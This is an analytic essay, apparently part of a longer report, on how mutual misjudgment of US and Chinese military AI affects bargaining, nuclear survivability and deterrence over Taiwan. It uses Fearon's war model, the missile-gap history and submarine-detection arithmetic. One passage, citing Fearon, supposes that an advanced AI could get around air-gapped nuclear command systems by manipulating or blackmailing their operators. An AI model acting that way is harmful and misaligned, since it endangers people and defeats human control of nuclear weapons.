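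Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry have more reason to show their capabilities, especially ones they could replace and that the rival might be unable to counter, although secrecy was long thought to be the normal choice. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes how a state can also reveal part of a capability so that its rivals waste money defending against something they only partly understand.

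Secrecy can also leave a government confused about its own strength. Very few American officials have access to all of the country's secret programs. Green and Long report that some weapons appear in wargames only as "magic pixie dust", as one participant put it, and players are told to trust that they exist and work. Holmes adds that a weapon too secret for crews to practice with may perform badly when they need it.

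The way China's leaders talk about AI adds to the uncertainty. Krause and colleagues describe the leaders' definition of "intelligentization" as deliberately vague. The PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) suggests that the military may no longer be able to keep that promise.

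### Four ways to be wrong

Each government can overrate or underrate the other, which makes four possible mistakes.

| Misjudgment | Likely error |
|---|---|
| Washington overrates Chinese AI | It gives up something it could have defended, or spends heavily to close a gap that does not exist |
| Washington underrates Chinese AI | It refuses a compromise and enters a war that it is likely to lose |
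| Beijing overrates American AI | It avoids a war it could have won, but fears for its nuclear missiles and builds more |
| Beijing underrates American AI | It attacks in the hope of a quick victory and gets a long or losing war |

Underrating a rival is the more direct route to war, because it makes the likely losses from fighting look small. Overrating a rival tends to make a government more careful about starting a war but more anxious about its own survival.

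Governments can also judge each other's weapons correctly and still misjudge what the other will do. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, recalls that people at a recent conference on the PLA kept asking how China would respond to American strikes or changes in American deployments. Knowing the number and quality of China's drones would not answer that question. Autonomous systems make intentions harder to judge, because an attack might not reflect a government's decision. American and Chinese security experts cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warn that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was behind an AI system's interference with nuclear command.

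### How a disagreement about strength can cause a war

War is expensive for both sides, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why they sometimes fail. In its example, two players divide $100, but either can choose to fight for the whole sum. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning, so a fight is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gave them more than that. If both feel certain of winning, however, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both.

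The same reasoning applies to a dispute over Taiwan. Suppose control over the island's future is worth 100 to each government, and a war would do each of them damage worth 10. China, confident in its AI, puts its chance of winning at 0.8. It expects a war to be worth 80 − 10 = 70, so it demands at least 70 in any deal. The United States puts China's chance at only 0.5. It expects a war to be worth 50 − 10 = 40, so it will concede at most 60. No deal is acceptable to both governments, although each is acting sensibly on what it believes.

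If both accept 0.8 as the correct figure, China still demands at least 70. The United States now expects only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war, so it would concede up to 90. Any split that gives China between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting.

In general, if China puts its chance of winning at *a* and the United States puts China's chance at *b*, a deal exists only when

100 × (*a* − *b*) ≤ the two sides' war costs added together.

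With costs of 10 each, the estimates can differ by at most 0.2. A Chinese lead that both governments measure correctly changes the terms of the settlement but does not prevent one. The settlement may still be bad for Taiwan, which could lose much of its self-government in a split of 80 to 20.

The model also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because governments can link issues or trade concessions. A settlement over Taiwan could cover arms sales, foreign ties and the island's degree of autonomy. But Fearon notes that nationalism has made territory much harder to trade than it was in the age of princes, and both Chinese and Taiwanese leaders would face that problem.

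The two governments could in principle remove the disagreement by comparing what they know. Rational leaders should realize that their own estimate leaves out the other side's secrets. But each government has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, so the other will not take its word. Each also has a reason to hide the details, since revealing how it plans to win could make it less likely to win.

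Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 percent. Japan's estimate was better informed because Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its largely untested army had improved. Japan could not simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan would have given away the advantage of striking first. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

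China could end up in Japan's position, with an untested force much better than Washington believed and no convincing way to prove it except by showing the software that made it better. Fearon points out that a rising state may even seek a fight to show that it is stronger than others realize.

### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons make war much more destructive, which makes a deal easier to find. Suppose each government puts the damage from a nuclear war at 1,000, ten times the value of the prize, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a war over Taiwan would go nuclear. That adds 50 to the damage each side expects from fighting, for a total of 60. With the same conflicting estimates of 0.8 and 0.5, China would now settle for 20, and the United States would rather concede everything than fight. Even a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war would be just enough to make one deal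 possible, at 65.

The effect depends on what both governments believe about escalation. If each expects autonomous forces to settle the war in days, before anyone considers using nuclear weapons, both might treat the nuclear risk as zero. Their expected losses from war would then fall back to 10 each, and there would no longer be a deal that both would accept.

If only the United States fears nuclear war, a deal is still possible, but it has to give China at least 70. The less frightened side can hold out for more, which gives each government a reason to look unafraid even when it is not. Fearon shows that a state unsure of its rival's willingness to fight will often push hard enough to run some risk of war, provided it would not lose too much by fighting. Nuclear weapons therefore reduce the temptation to take such risks, but a leader who badly misjudges the rival could still go too far.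 The calculation also depends on both sides being able to retaliate, which AI might put in doubt if it could find hidden missiles.

### What Chinese strategists believe

The best recent evidence on Chinese beliefs comes from a November review by Chris Buckley of the New York Times, which covered more than 100 recent Chinese studies and drew on interviews with experts and former American officials. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of that review, reports that Chinese military researchers worry AI will help American forces detect, track and destroy Chinese missiles faster, which would weaken China's second-strike capability.

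Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could shorten American nuclear decisions from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their estimate is not evidence that any American system works this way. With only 90 seconds to decide, the Pentagon would find it difficult to honor its 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop in any meaningful sense.

The estimate could still influence Chinese policy if senior officers believe it. A government that expects its opponent to decide in 90 seconds may feel it needs faster warning systems or more missiles ready to fire. China has about 620 nuclear warheads and has built around 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. Forecasters widely expect it to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The studies cannot show how much fear of American AI has contributed to this expansion.

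Earlier research found a similar sense among Chinese writers that their country was behind. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and had both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities or companies. The writers generally admired American AI and wrote about catching up with the United States rather than overtaking it. Some described China's military AI as relatively backward.

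Chinese interest grew quickly after two American developments. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep its military advantage through new technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. The most cited of the 140 articles was about AlphaGo and its military potential. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defense University, who co-wrote it, warned in another article that a country that fell behind in intelligentization might never catch up, because it might not have time during a war.

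A few writers were more skeptical. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned that adopting AI based on a vague understanding could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Skeptics were rare in the sample, as people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Writers in the sample may also have stressed the American lead to win funding at home.

Both reviews rely on published work, so neither shows what China's leaders read in secret. The older one also ends in 2022, before China had models like Kimi K3. But the fears about nuclear survival reported in the 2026 review suggest anxiety about the United States has lasted, even as the gap between the two countries' models has narrowed to months.

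This habit of looking up to American AI could delay China's recognition of its own lead. American officials might focus on their advantage in chips and miss a Chinese lead that came from faster adoption. Suppose China's true chance of winning was 0.8 but both governments still believed it was 0.5. Any deal giving China between 40 and 60 would keep the peace. The danger would come if a large exercise or a small clash convinced Beijing of its strength while Washington believed the old figure. China's demands would rise to 70, and the United States would still refuse anything above 60.

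### Why Americans once saw a missile gap

American politicians and journalists have often overestimated China's progress in AI, the opposite of the mistake Chinese strategists make. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* describes a popular story in Washington that China has already won the AI race. In a 2021 Reuters report, for example, the Pentagon's former software chief said China had won. Current evidence on models and chips suggests that it has not.

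The best-known American overestimate of a rival is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and within months it put the first two artificial satellites into orbit. American intelligence had to predict an entire missile force from very little evidence. The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* from the period counted at least four and possibly six test firings since that August.

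American forecasts of the Soviet missile force were far too high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA predicted in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force predicted 500. In early 1960 the CIA still expected 36 by the end of the year, but the Soviet Union had deployed only two.

A CIA review (1975) blamed mistaken American estimates of Soviet ICBMs on "an information gap of major proportions", which the Soviets worked hard to maintain. But British analysts made better estimates from much the same raw intelligence, which suggests that American assumptions also contributed to the error. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) also stresses how strongly the Soviet successes of 1957 impressed analysts, politicians and the public. After a test showed that the Soviets could build a missile, many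 Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds.

Something similar could happen with AI. When a Chinese model beats American ones at building web pages, or autonomous jets roll through Beijing, observers may assume the PLA has comparable systems in large numbers. Each side could then spend heavily on weapons to match a force the other does not have.

Satellites eventually disproved the belief in a missile gap. The first successful mission of the CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, narrowed the range of possible Soviet missile numbers. *Of myths and missiles* explains that another mission in late 1961 proved that no ICBMs were hidden across the unexplored parts of Siberia. Nothing comparable exists for AI, because a satellite cannot rule out that a data center contains a better targeting program. A mistaken belief in an "AI gap" might therefore last much longer than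 the four years that one lasted.

### When ignorance makes leaders careful

Partial knowledge does not always make war more likely, because a leader who recognizes how little anyone knows about military AI may decide that starting a war is too big a gamble. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that rivals have a reason to cooperate because no country can be confident of winning an AI arms race.

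In the bargaining model, doubt can make a deal possible. Suppose Chinese generals promise a 0.9 chance of victory if their AI works as it did in exercises, but China's leaders see an even chance that American countermeasures will defeat it, leaving them only a 0.3 chance of winning. The leaders' overall estimate is then 0.6 instead of 0.8, and their minimum demand falls from 70 to 50. The United States would still concede up to 60, so a deal exists again. If American leaders admitted that they might have missed something in China's arsenal, they would raise their own estimate of China's chances, which would make a deal easier still.

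Unpredictable weapons can discourage war in another way. Fearon notes that military technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely may make fighting less attractive to leaders who care most about survival. Suppose a war would once have reliably given China 60 percent of what it wanted, while a war between autonomous forces offers a 60 percent chance of everything and a 40 percent chance of nothing. The average gain is the same, but if a cautious leader's satisfaction rises only with the square root of the gain, the gamble is worth no more to that leader than a guaranteed 36 percent, even before counting losses from fighting.

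This kind of caution requires leaders to know that they are uncertain. During the missile gap debate, many Americans treated a guess as a fact, and a confident commander or an AI forecast with a precise percentage could encourage the same mistake. The effect of uncertainty also depends on what leaders doubt. Beijing has a reason to wait if it doubts that an invasion would succeed, but if it doubts that its nuclear missiles could survive an attack, it has a reason to build more of them or to fire sooner in a crisis.

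The restraint may also be temporary. The essay warns that gaining confidence about who is winning could be dangerous, because a government that believes it is losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones. Better intelligence would therefore help most if it reached both governments at about the same time and reassured the weaker one that its nuclear forces would survive.

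## Could a Chinese lead in AI disarm the American nuclear force?

A Chinese lead in AI would probably not let China destroy the American nuclear force in a first strike, because China would have to sink every American missile submarine at sea before any of them fired. But AI could make the submarines easier to find. If American leaders stopped trusting the submarines to survive, they might protect their ability to retaliate in ways that made nuclear war more likely.

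### What each side has

The United States has about six times as many nuclear warheads as China. The American figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey for the Swedish research institute SIPRI. Most of the Chinese figures come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads available for use | 3,700 | 620 |
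| Warheads deployed with forces | 1,770 | About 34 |
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 400 | 343 launchers, many still empty |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | None | 132 launchers |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 20 |

China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles, and the estimate of 34 deployed warheads is very uncertain. The Pentagon says that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of its new silos, but there is no public evidence that those missiles carry warheads.

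The American force is much readier to fire. Each of the 400 silo missiles has one warhead. Submarines carry about 970 more, and another 300 or so are at bomber bases. Two of the 14 submarines are usually in long-term maintenance, and one or two others may be out of service for shorter work. A submarine on patrol carries up to 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, or about 80 to 100 in total.

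### Silos and bombers

China already knows where the American missile silos are, since they have been in the same places for decades, but it has too few warheads for a reliable attack on them. A planner might aim two warheads at each silo in case one failed, so attacking 400 silos would take 800 warheads, about twice as many as China has for its intercontinental missiles. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, about 4 percent of the silos would survive, leaving 16 missiles. AI could improve accuracy and planning, but China would still need more warheads. Any warheads that hit a silo after its missile had launched would also be wasted.

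The bombers are easier to destroy because they have only three main bases and cheap weapons can hit them on the ground. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda's estimate of the Russian fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60. China's strength in small drones would suit such an attack, although someone would have to launch the drones near American airfields. In a crisis, the United States could scatter its bombers, as Russia did with many of its own.

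American submarines carry more than half of the country's deployed nuclear warheads and are the only part of the force that relies mainly on hiding to survive.

### From finding a submarine to sinking it

To sink a submarine, China would have to detect it, identify it, track it, send its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moved away. AI would help most with the early steps. A trained program could pick out a faint signal from the heavy noise that ocean sensors record and combine it with readings from other sensors. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes Task Force Ocean, an American naval research program that tried to build software that could track better than people.

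Physics limits the distance at which even better software could help detect a submarine. The magnetic disturbance from a steel hull weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector 1,000 times as sensitive would work only about 10 times as far away. Even if each sensor could cover a radius of 10 kilometers, watching 10 million square kilometers of ocean at once would take about 32,000 sensors. American submarines can hide in an even larger area because their missiles can fly more than 12,000 kilometers.

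China could instead try to detect the submarines as they left port and follow them. They sail from one base on each coast, so China would know where to wait. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones could do this soon. They would have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but they are small and have little power. They would also struggle to report what they found, because radio signals travel poorly through seawater. The US Navy could also hunt for the drones, since they would be operating close to its bases.

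Striking a submarine quickly matters as much as detecting it. Suppose a submarine can move at 20 kilometers an hour, and a weapon can sink it from 2 kilometers away. If the weapon arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting, the submarine could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of where it was seen, an area 25 times as large as the one the weapon covers. If the weapon arrives within 6 minutes, one is enough. A ballistic missile from China would take roughly half an hour to reach much of the Pacific, so China would need either continuous tracking or armed vessels close to every submarine.

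### The chance that one boat survives

Assume that the United States has eight missile submarines at sea and that China has a 0.9 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

If China has a 50 percent chance of destroying each boat, its chance of destroying all eight is about 0.4 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all eight, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one.

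Even a 0.9 chance of sinking a given boat would be hard to achieve. If sinking it takes five steps, each step has to work about 98 percent of the time. If each step works 95 percent of the time, China would sink any one boat 77 percent of the time and all eight only 13 percent of the time. A single surviving boat could devastate dozens of Chinese cities.

This arithmetic assumes that the boats' fates are independent, which may well be wrong. All 14 American boats belong to the same class, so a sensor that can find one can probably find the rest. Suppose there is an even chance that a Chinese sensing breakthrough works. If it does, China has a 0.95 chance of sinking each boat, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.05. Each boat still faces a 0.5 chance of destruction overall, but the chance of losing all eight is about 0.33, more than eighty times as high as before.

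In this example there is also a 0.33 chance that all eight survive. China would find it hard to know which outcome to expect. It could practice following one boat in peacetime, but a rehearsal against the whole fleet might alert the Americans, and the attack itself could be tried only once.

In the earlier first-strike model, a country attacks when it thinks its chance of being attacked is above F/S, where F is the damage it expects to suffer if it strikes first and S is the damage if it is struck first. With F at 95 and S at 100, that threshold is 95 percent. If submarines were the only source of retaliation, a one-in-three chance of destroying them all would lower F to about 63 and the threshold to about 63 percent. A 90 percent chance would lower the threshold to about 10 percent. A sensing breakthrough could therefore make a crisis more dangerous long before it made a disarming strike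 reliable.

China could also try to stop launch orders from reaching the whole fleet, without having to find it, by attacking NC3, the systems that carry those orders. AI could search for flaws in the software or break the codes that protect messages. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), warns that broken encryption could lead to forged messages and escalation. AI has already helped find weaknesses in internet cryptography, although nobody has said that these weaknesses affect nuclear systems.

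James Fearon considers such an attack in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He proposes air-gapping the systems, which means physically disconnecting them from outside networks. An advanced AI might get around this by manipulating or blackmailing the people who run them. Fearon says he does not know what could be done about that, but suspects that a world with such an AI would have worse problems. Cutting communications would also be risky for China, because it could not know what orders the submarine crews already had.

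Missile defense would be China's last chance to stop the surviving warheads. If one submarine fired 80 warheads and Chinese defenses stopped 90 percent of them, 8 would get through. For even odds of stopping all 80, the defenses would need a better than 99 percent chance of intercepting each one. AI could help tell real warheads from decoys, but China could never test its defenses against a full attack. Fearon adds that an opponent facing good missile defenses could deliver nuclear weapons by other means, including smuggling.

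### Does AI help the finder or the hider?

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. States protect nuclear weapons by hardening them, as with concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and that better sensors have made hiding less effective. AI strengthens their argument about sensors because it can search more data than human analysts could.

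Lieber and Press's argument applies better to a small arsenal than to a large one. An attacker who destroys 95 percent of a force of 20 missiles leaves one, while destroying the same share of the 1,370 American warheads on land-based and submarine missiles would leave about 70. So even if Lieber and Press are right about the trend, China in 2026 has more to fear from it than the United States.

Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes AI as useful for deception as well as detection. A decoy that imitates a submarine's sound or magnetic field can fool a program that uses those signals to recognize submarines. Suppose the United States released 72 underwater decoys that China could not tell apart from the eight real American submarines. If China had enough weapons nearby to attack 40 of the 80 targets, and every attack worked, its chance of hitting all eight submarines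 would be about 0.3 percent.

Good decoys would restore most of the safety that American submarines had lost to a better sensor. But a Chinese lead in AI might include better ways to recognize decoys, and the US Navy could not be sure its decoys were working. It might therefore keep worrying about its submarines even when China was chasing decoys.

Fearon agrees with Geist that AI is unlikely to make a successful disarming strike possible, and he extends the argument to systems far more capable than today's. He concedes that anyone free to credit a future AI with any power can imagine a way to win, so he asks what even a superintelligent system could not do. It could not predict a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private, or find good data on a kind of war that has never happened. A disarming strike requires an enormous number of things to go right at once, and the attacker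 could not run a realistic trial.

Fearon concludes that a country able to destroy some of its enemy's cities would be dangerous to invade, even for an attacker with swarms of AI-enabled drones. He sees this shared vulnerability as the core of the nuclear revolution and thinks AI does not undo it. His argument is stronger on whether a leader could rely on a disarming strike than on whether a frightened leader might try one anyway. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

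The most worrying example for the American side is in the OpenAI paper, where Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040, sensors would then be as good as people might otherwise have expected in 2130. The US Navy is building at least 12 Columbia-class submarines to replace its current boats. In this scenario, before the twelfth had made its first deployment, sensors would already be as good as anyone would have expected about fifty years after the end of its planned life.

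The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't predict when it might happen. One possible route it names is superconductors, which can detect very small magnetic disturbances but are hard to use at sea because they have to be extremely cold. AI is starting to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough. Discoveries in cryptography can happen entirely inside a data center, but a new submarine sensor would also need materials, factories, sea trials and thousands of deployed copies, and the United States might notice some of that work.

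The answer depends on the kind of AI lead China has. Its most plausible path to military dominance is faster adoption and mass production of drones, neither of which would necessarily speed up basic science. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times as much computing power could make discoveries decisively faster. If so, the United States has the advantage in 2026. China could lead in a battle near Taiwan and still be behind in the research most likely to expose submarines.

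### How confidence would shift

Most of the published worry is now on the Chinese side. The New York Times review found that Chinese military researchers fear American AI will find their missiles. The truck-mounted launchers are an obvious target for drones that can watch a large area for hours. But the United States would have to track all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons, and strike before the launchers drove away. Horowitz thinks so much could go wrong, especially while China was trying to hide the launchers, that an attacker would probably hesitate.

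China is building up its nuclear force. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that since the 1960s Beijing has sized that force according to which country its leaders saw as the main adversary. If so, the growth since 2019 is more a response to the United States than a new ambition. Many people in Washington instead see a race to match the American arsenal.

China is also preparing to fire faster. The Pentagon says that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes. China could then fire before the incoming warheads landed. In December 2024 it test-fired several missiles in quick succession, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Beijing still promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

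A Chinese lead in AI could ease this fear. Better sensors and drones could help China keep American attack submarines away from its six missile submarines, which are becoming more useful. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific in July 2026, and that the Pentagon believes China's deployed submarines already carry a longer-range model. If Chinese leaders trusted their submarines and missile trucks to survive, they would have less reason to keep silo missiles ready to fire within minutes.

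The same progress could create a new fear in Washington, since a network that protected Chinese submarines might also help find American ones. Horowitz argues that countries confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways, so a less confident United States might be more likely to do so. He gives the example of Russia, which considers its conventional forces weaker than America's and has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia says it tested Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, in October 2025. The following month, Russia launched a submarine designed to carry the drone.

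The United States has so far chosen differently. In 2016 the head of its nuclear bomber and missile command said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, partly because of the plane's nuclear mission. A Chinese lead would put the United States in something like Russia's present position, and American leaders might reconsider. But Russia is only one case, and it had other reasons to develop such weapons, including worries about American missile defense.

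China could also become overconfident. Horowitz expects militaries to overrate new AI systems at first, and he warns that a military that believes it has an advantage in surveillance could take more risks in a crisis. For example, an AI system might report that it had located all eight American submarines when it had found three submarines and five decoys.

### How Washington might respond

**Launch on warning** means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The United States already keeps its silo missiles ready for this. A president who trusted the submarines to be able to retaliate after an attack could choose to wait. Without that trust, the president would face much more pressure to fire the 400 silo missiles before losing them.

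If the United States planned to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, a Chinese first strike would be less attractive, because many of the silos might be empty by the time China's warheads arrived. But a false alarm would also be more likely to start a nuclear war. The American system relies on two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, to confirm an attack, and a government in a hurry might act on the first alert. AI that recognized launches sooner could help by giving the president more time, but only if the president used it to check the warning.

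**Pre-delegation** would let military commanders launch nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. It would protect against an attack on Washington or on NC3. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter for a similar purpose. By most accounts, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the military leadership. Experts disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

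Pre-delegation would keep a human in the loop, but that human would no longer be the president, and the Pentagon's 2022 promise was about the president's decisions. It would also be dangerous given Chinese plans to win a conventional war by breaking American networks, because some of the same satellites and communications links may serve both conventional and nuclear forces. China might cut them to stop American ships from coordinating, and a submarine captain might take the silence to mean that Washington had been destroyed.

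Deploying more warheads would be the easiest response to start. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian deployed nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The United States has about 1,325 warheads in storage for its land- and submarine-based missiles, nearly as many as those missiles carry now.

Adding warheads would do little about the problem that caused the fear. If China can find a submarine, it does not matter how many warheads are aboard. Extra warheads would also make the silos better targets. China now has to use two warheads to destroy one, but if each silo missile carried two, the exchange would be even. Each side would then have a stronger reason to fire first.

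The United States is also trying to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, much faster. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that the effort cuts corners on safety and risks nuclear instability to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. If Zhang is right about how Beijing sizes its force, a larger American arsenal would probably lead to a larger Chinese one. Russia might respond too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent using missiles and bombers it already has.

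Making the submarines harder to destroy would be less destabilizing than launch on warning or pre-delegation. If each boat had a 0.9 chance of being destroyed, keeping ten at sea instead of eight would lower the chance of losing them all from 0.43 to 0.35. Decoys and quieter boats could lower it much further, without forcing a president to decide faster. But new submarines take a long time to build. The first Columbia-class boat is 17 months behind schedule and will not go on patrol until 2031 at the earliest. If American leaders suddenly lost confidence in their submarines, they could adopt launch on warning and pre-delegation much sooner than they could build a better fleet.

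## Could the United States still deter a war over Taiwan?

The United States could probably still help deter an invasion of Taiwan if China led in military AI, but Taiwan would have to provide more of the deterrence. American forces have to cross an ocean and fight close to China, where better Chinese sensors and drones would hurt them most. Taiwan's troops are already there, and cheap drones could help them stop an invasion fleet, which has to come within their range. A blockade would be harder to deter because the vulnerable ships would be those supplying Taiwan.

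### How deterrence works now

The United States mainly tries to deter an invasion by denial. Its 2026 National Defense Strategy promises "a strong denial defense" along the first island chain, which includes Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. The strategist Toshi Yoshihara explains in Small Wars Journal's *Holding the Line* (2026) that one purpose is to prevent a fait accompli, in which China takes Taiwan before outside help can arrive. Blane and Rose argue in *Strength vs. Confrontation* (2026) that forces already in the region deter best because they can respond at once. They cite South Korea, which North Korea invaded five months after Washington left it outside its declared defensive perimeter in January 1950.

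The US Army is moving troops, equipment and supplies forward in the Pacific to be ready by 2027. Its commander there, General Ronald Clark, treats 2027 as a deadline for his own preparations, not a forecast of war, according to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

An invasion would be difficult even against today's defenses. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a CNAS study, cites an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed about 156,000 on the first day in Normandy in 1944, still the largest amphibious operation in history (McVann, 2026, *The Three Nevers*). China is working to increase its landing capacity. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart, 2026) points to civilian ferries that China has modified to launch amphibious armored vehicles, and to equipment for unloading without a port.

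Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said on December 5, 2026 that China was growing more confident that it could take Taiwan. In 18 months, China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles. Altman (2026) reports in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* that Paparo thinks the United States can do little to deter this build-up but can still deter an attack.

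Suppose Beijing values control of Taiwan at 100 and the harm from a war, including the risk of nuclear escalation, at 40. If China has a 30 percent chance of winning, an invasion has an expected value of 30 − 40 = −10, so China holds back. If AI raised that chance to 60 percent, the expected value would be 20. The United States would then have to restore the defenses or threaten at least 20 more in punishment.

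### What a Chinese lead would weaken

American aircraft would first have to survive within range of Chinese missiles. Spreading them over more airfields helps, because China then has to guess which ones to hit. If closing an airfield took 40 missiles, 800 missiles with enough range could close 20. If American aircraft were using 20 of 60 possible airfields and moving often, China would hit only about seven of those 20 by guessing. An AI system that sorted satellite images fast enough could let China hit all 20. China had 274 satellites in 2021 and now has more than 1,200, according to Paparo.

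China could not hide an invasion fleet of hundreds of ships, but it might be able to disguise the troopships within it. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect China to surround the troopships with warships, supply ships and militia boats that carry radar reflectors and false heat sources. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that the PLA already teaches troops to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that enemy AI misidentifies them. If China led in AI, its disguises would probably improve faster than the American software used to detect them.

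Distance would hurt the United States in an exchange of drones. In 2024 Paparo said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that unless American troops were on Taiwan, the United States would need long-range drones, which cost more, so it would have fewer.

Replacing lost weapons would be slow. A cargo ship at 20 knots takes about nine days to reach Taiwan from Hawaii and three from Guam. Chinese plans to break American networks also include attacks on supply systems. The war with Iran has used up American missiles too. Paparo says most of the anti-ship weapons are still in stock, but his command needs Patriot and THAAD interceptors, long-range cruise missiles and air-to-air weapons.

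These weaknesses could also make an American promise less believable. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a RAND dissertation, concludes that technology makes a commitment to a third country more credible when it improves the chance of winning or makes mobilization cheaper. If Washington expected to lose, Beijing would have more reason to doubt that the United States would fight.

### Does AI favor numbers, hiding or defense?

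A Chinese lead would matter less if AI generally helped the side that hides and defends. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a study by seven RAND researchers, divides war into four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense.

The RAND team expects AI to favor quantity. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the study, describes a battle between 300 superb robotic fighters and 950 simpler drones, with each fighter nine times as effective as a drone. By Lanchester's square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. Germany's first jet fighter had roughly a nine-to-one advantage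 over the American P-51 in the Second World War, and the RAND team doubts that anyone could do much better against an advanced opponent.

Winning by having more aircraft used to be expensive because each one needed a trained pilot. The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so a robotic fleet three times the size of a J-20 fleet would cost 64 percent as much.

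Taiwan has to stop China's ships, which are much slower to build than drones and which China has in much smaller numbers. It does not have to win a contest of drones against drones, which would favor China because China makes far more of them.

The RAND study describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would help forces hide by planning deception, including decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. A 2019 commentary in War on the Rocks proposed the idea and added that an army could put signs of fakery into its real signals, so that enemy software never learned to tell real from fake. The RAND study also notes that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. That is a weaker protection than it sounds, because an attacker may need only a good guess. A stronger protection is that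 AI cannot analyze information its sensors never collected.

Better concealment would help Taiwan's truck-mounted launchers more than China's fleet, because a launcher can sit in a garage until it fires, while a troopship has to cross open water.

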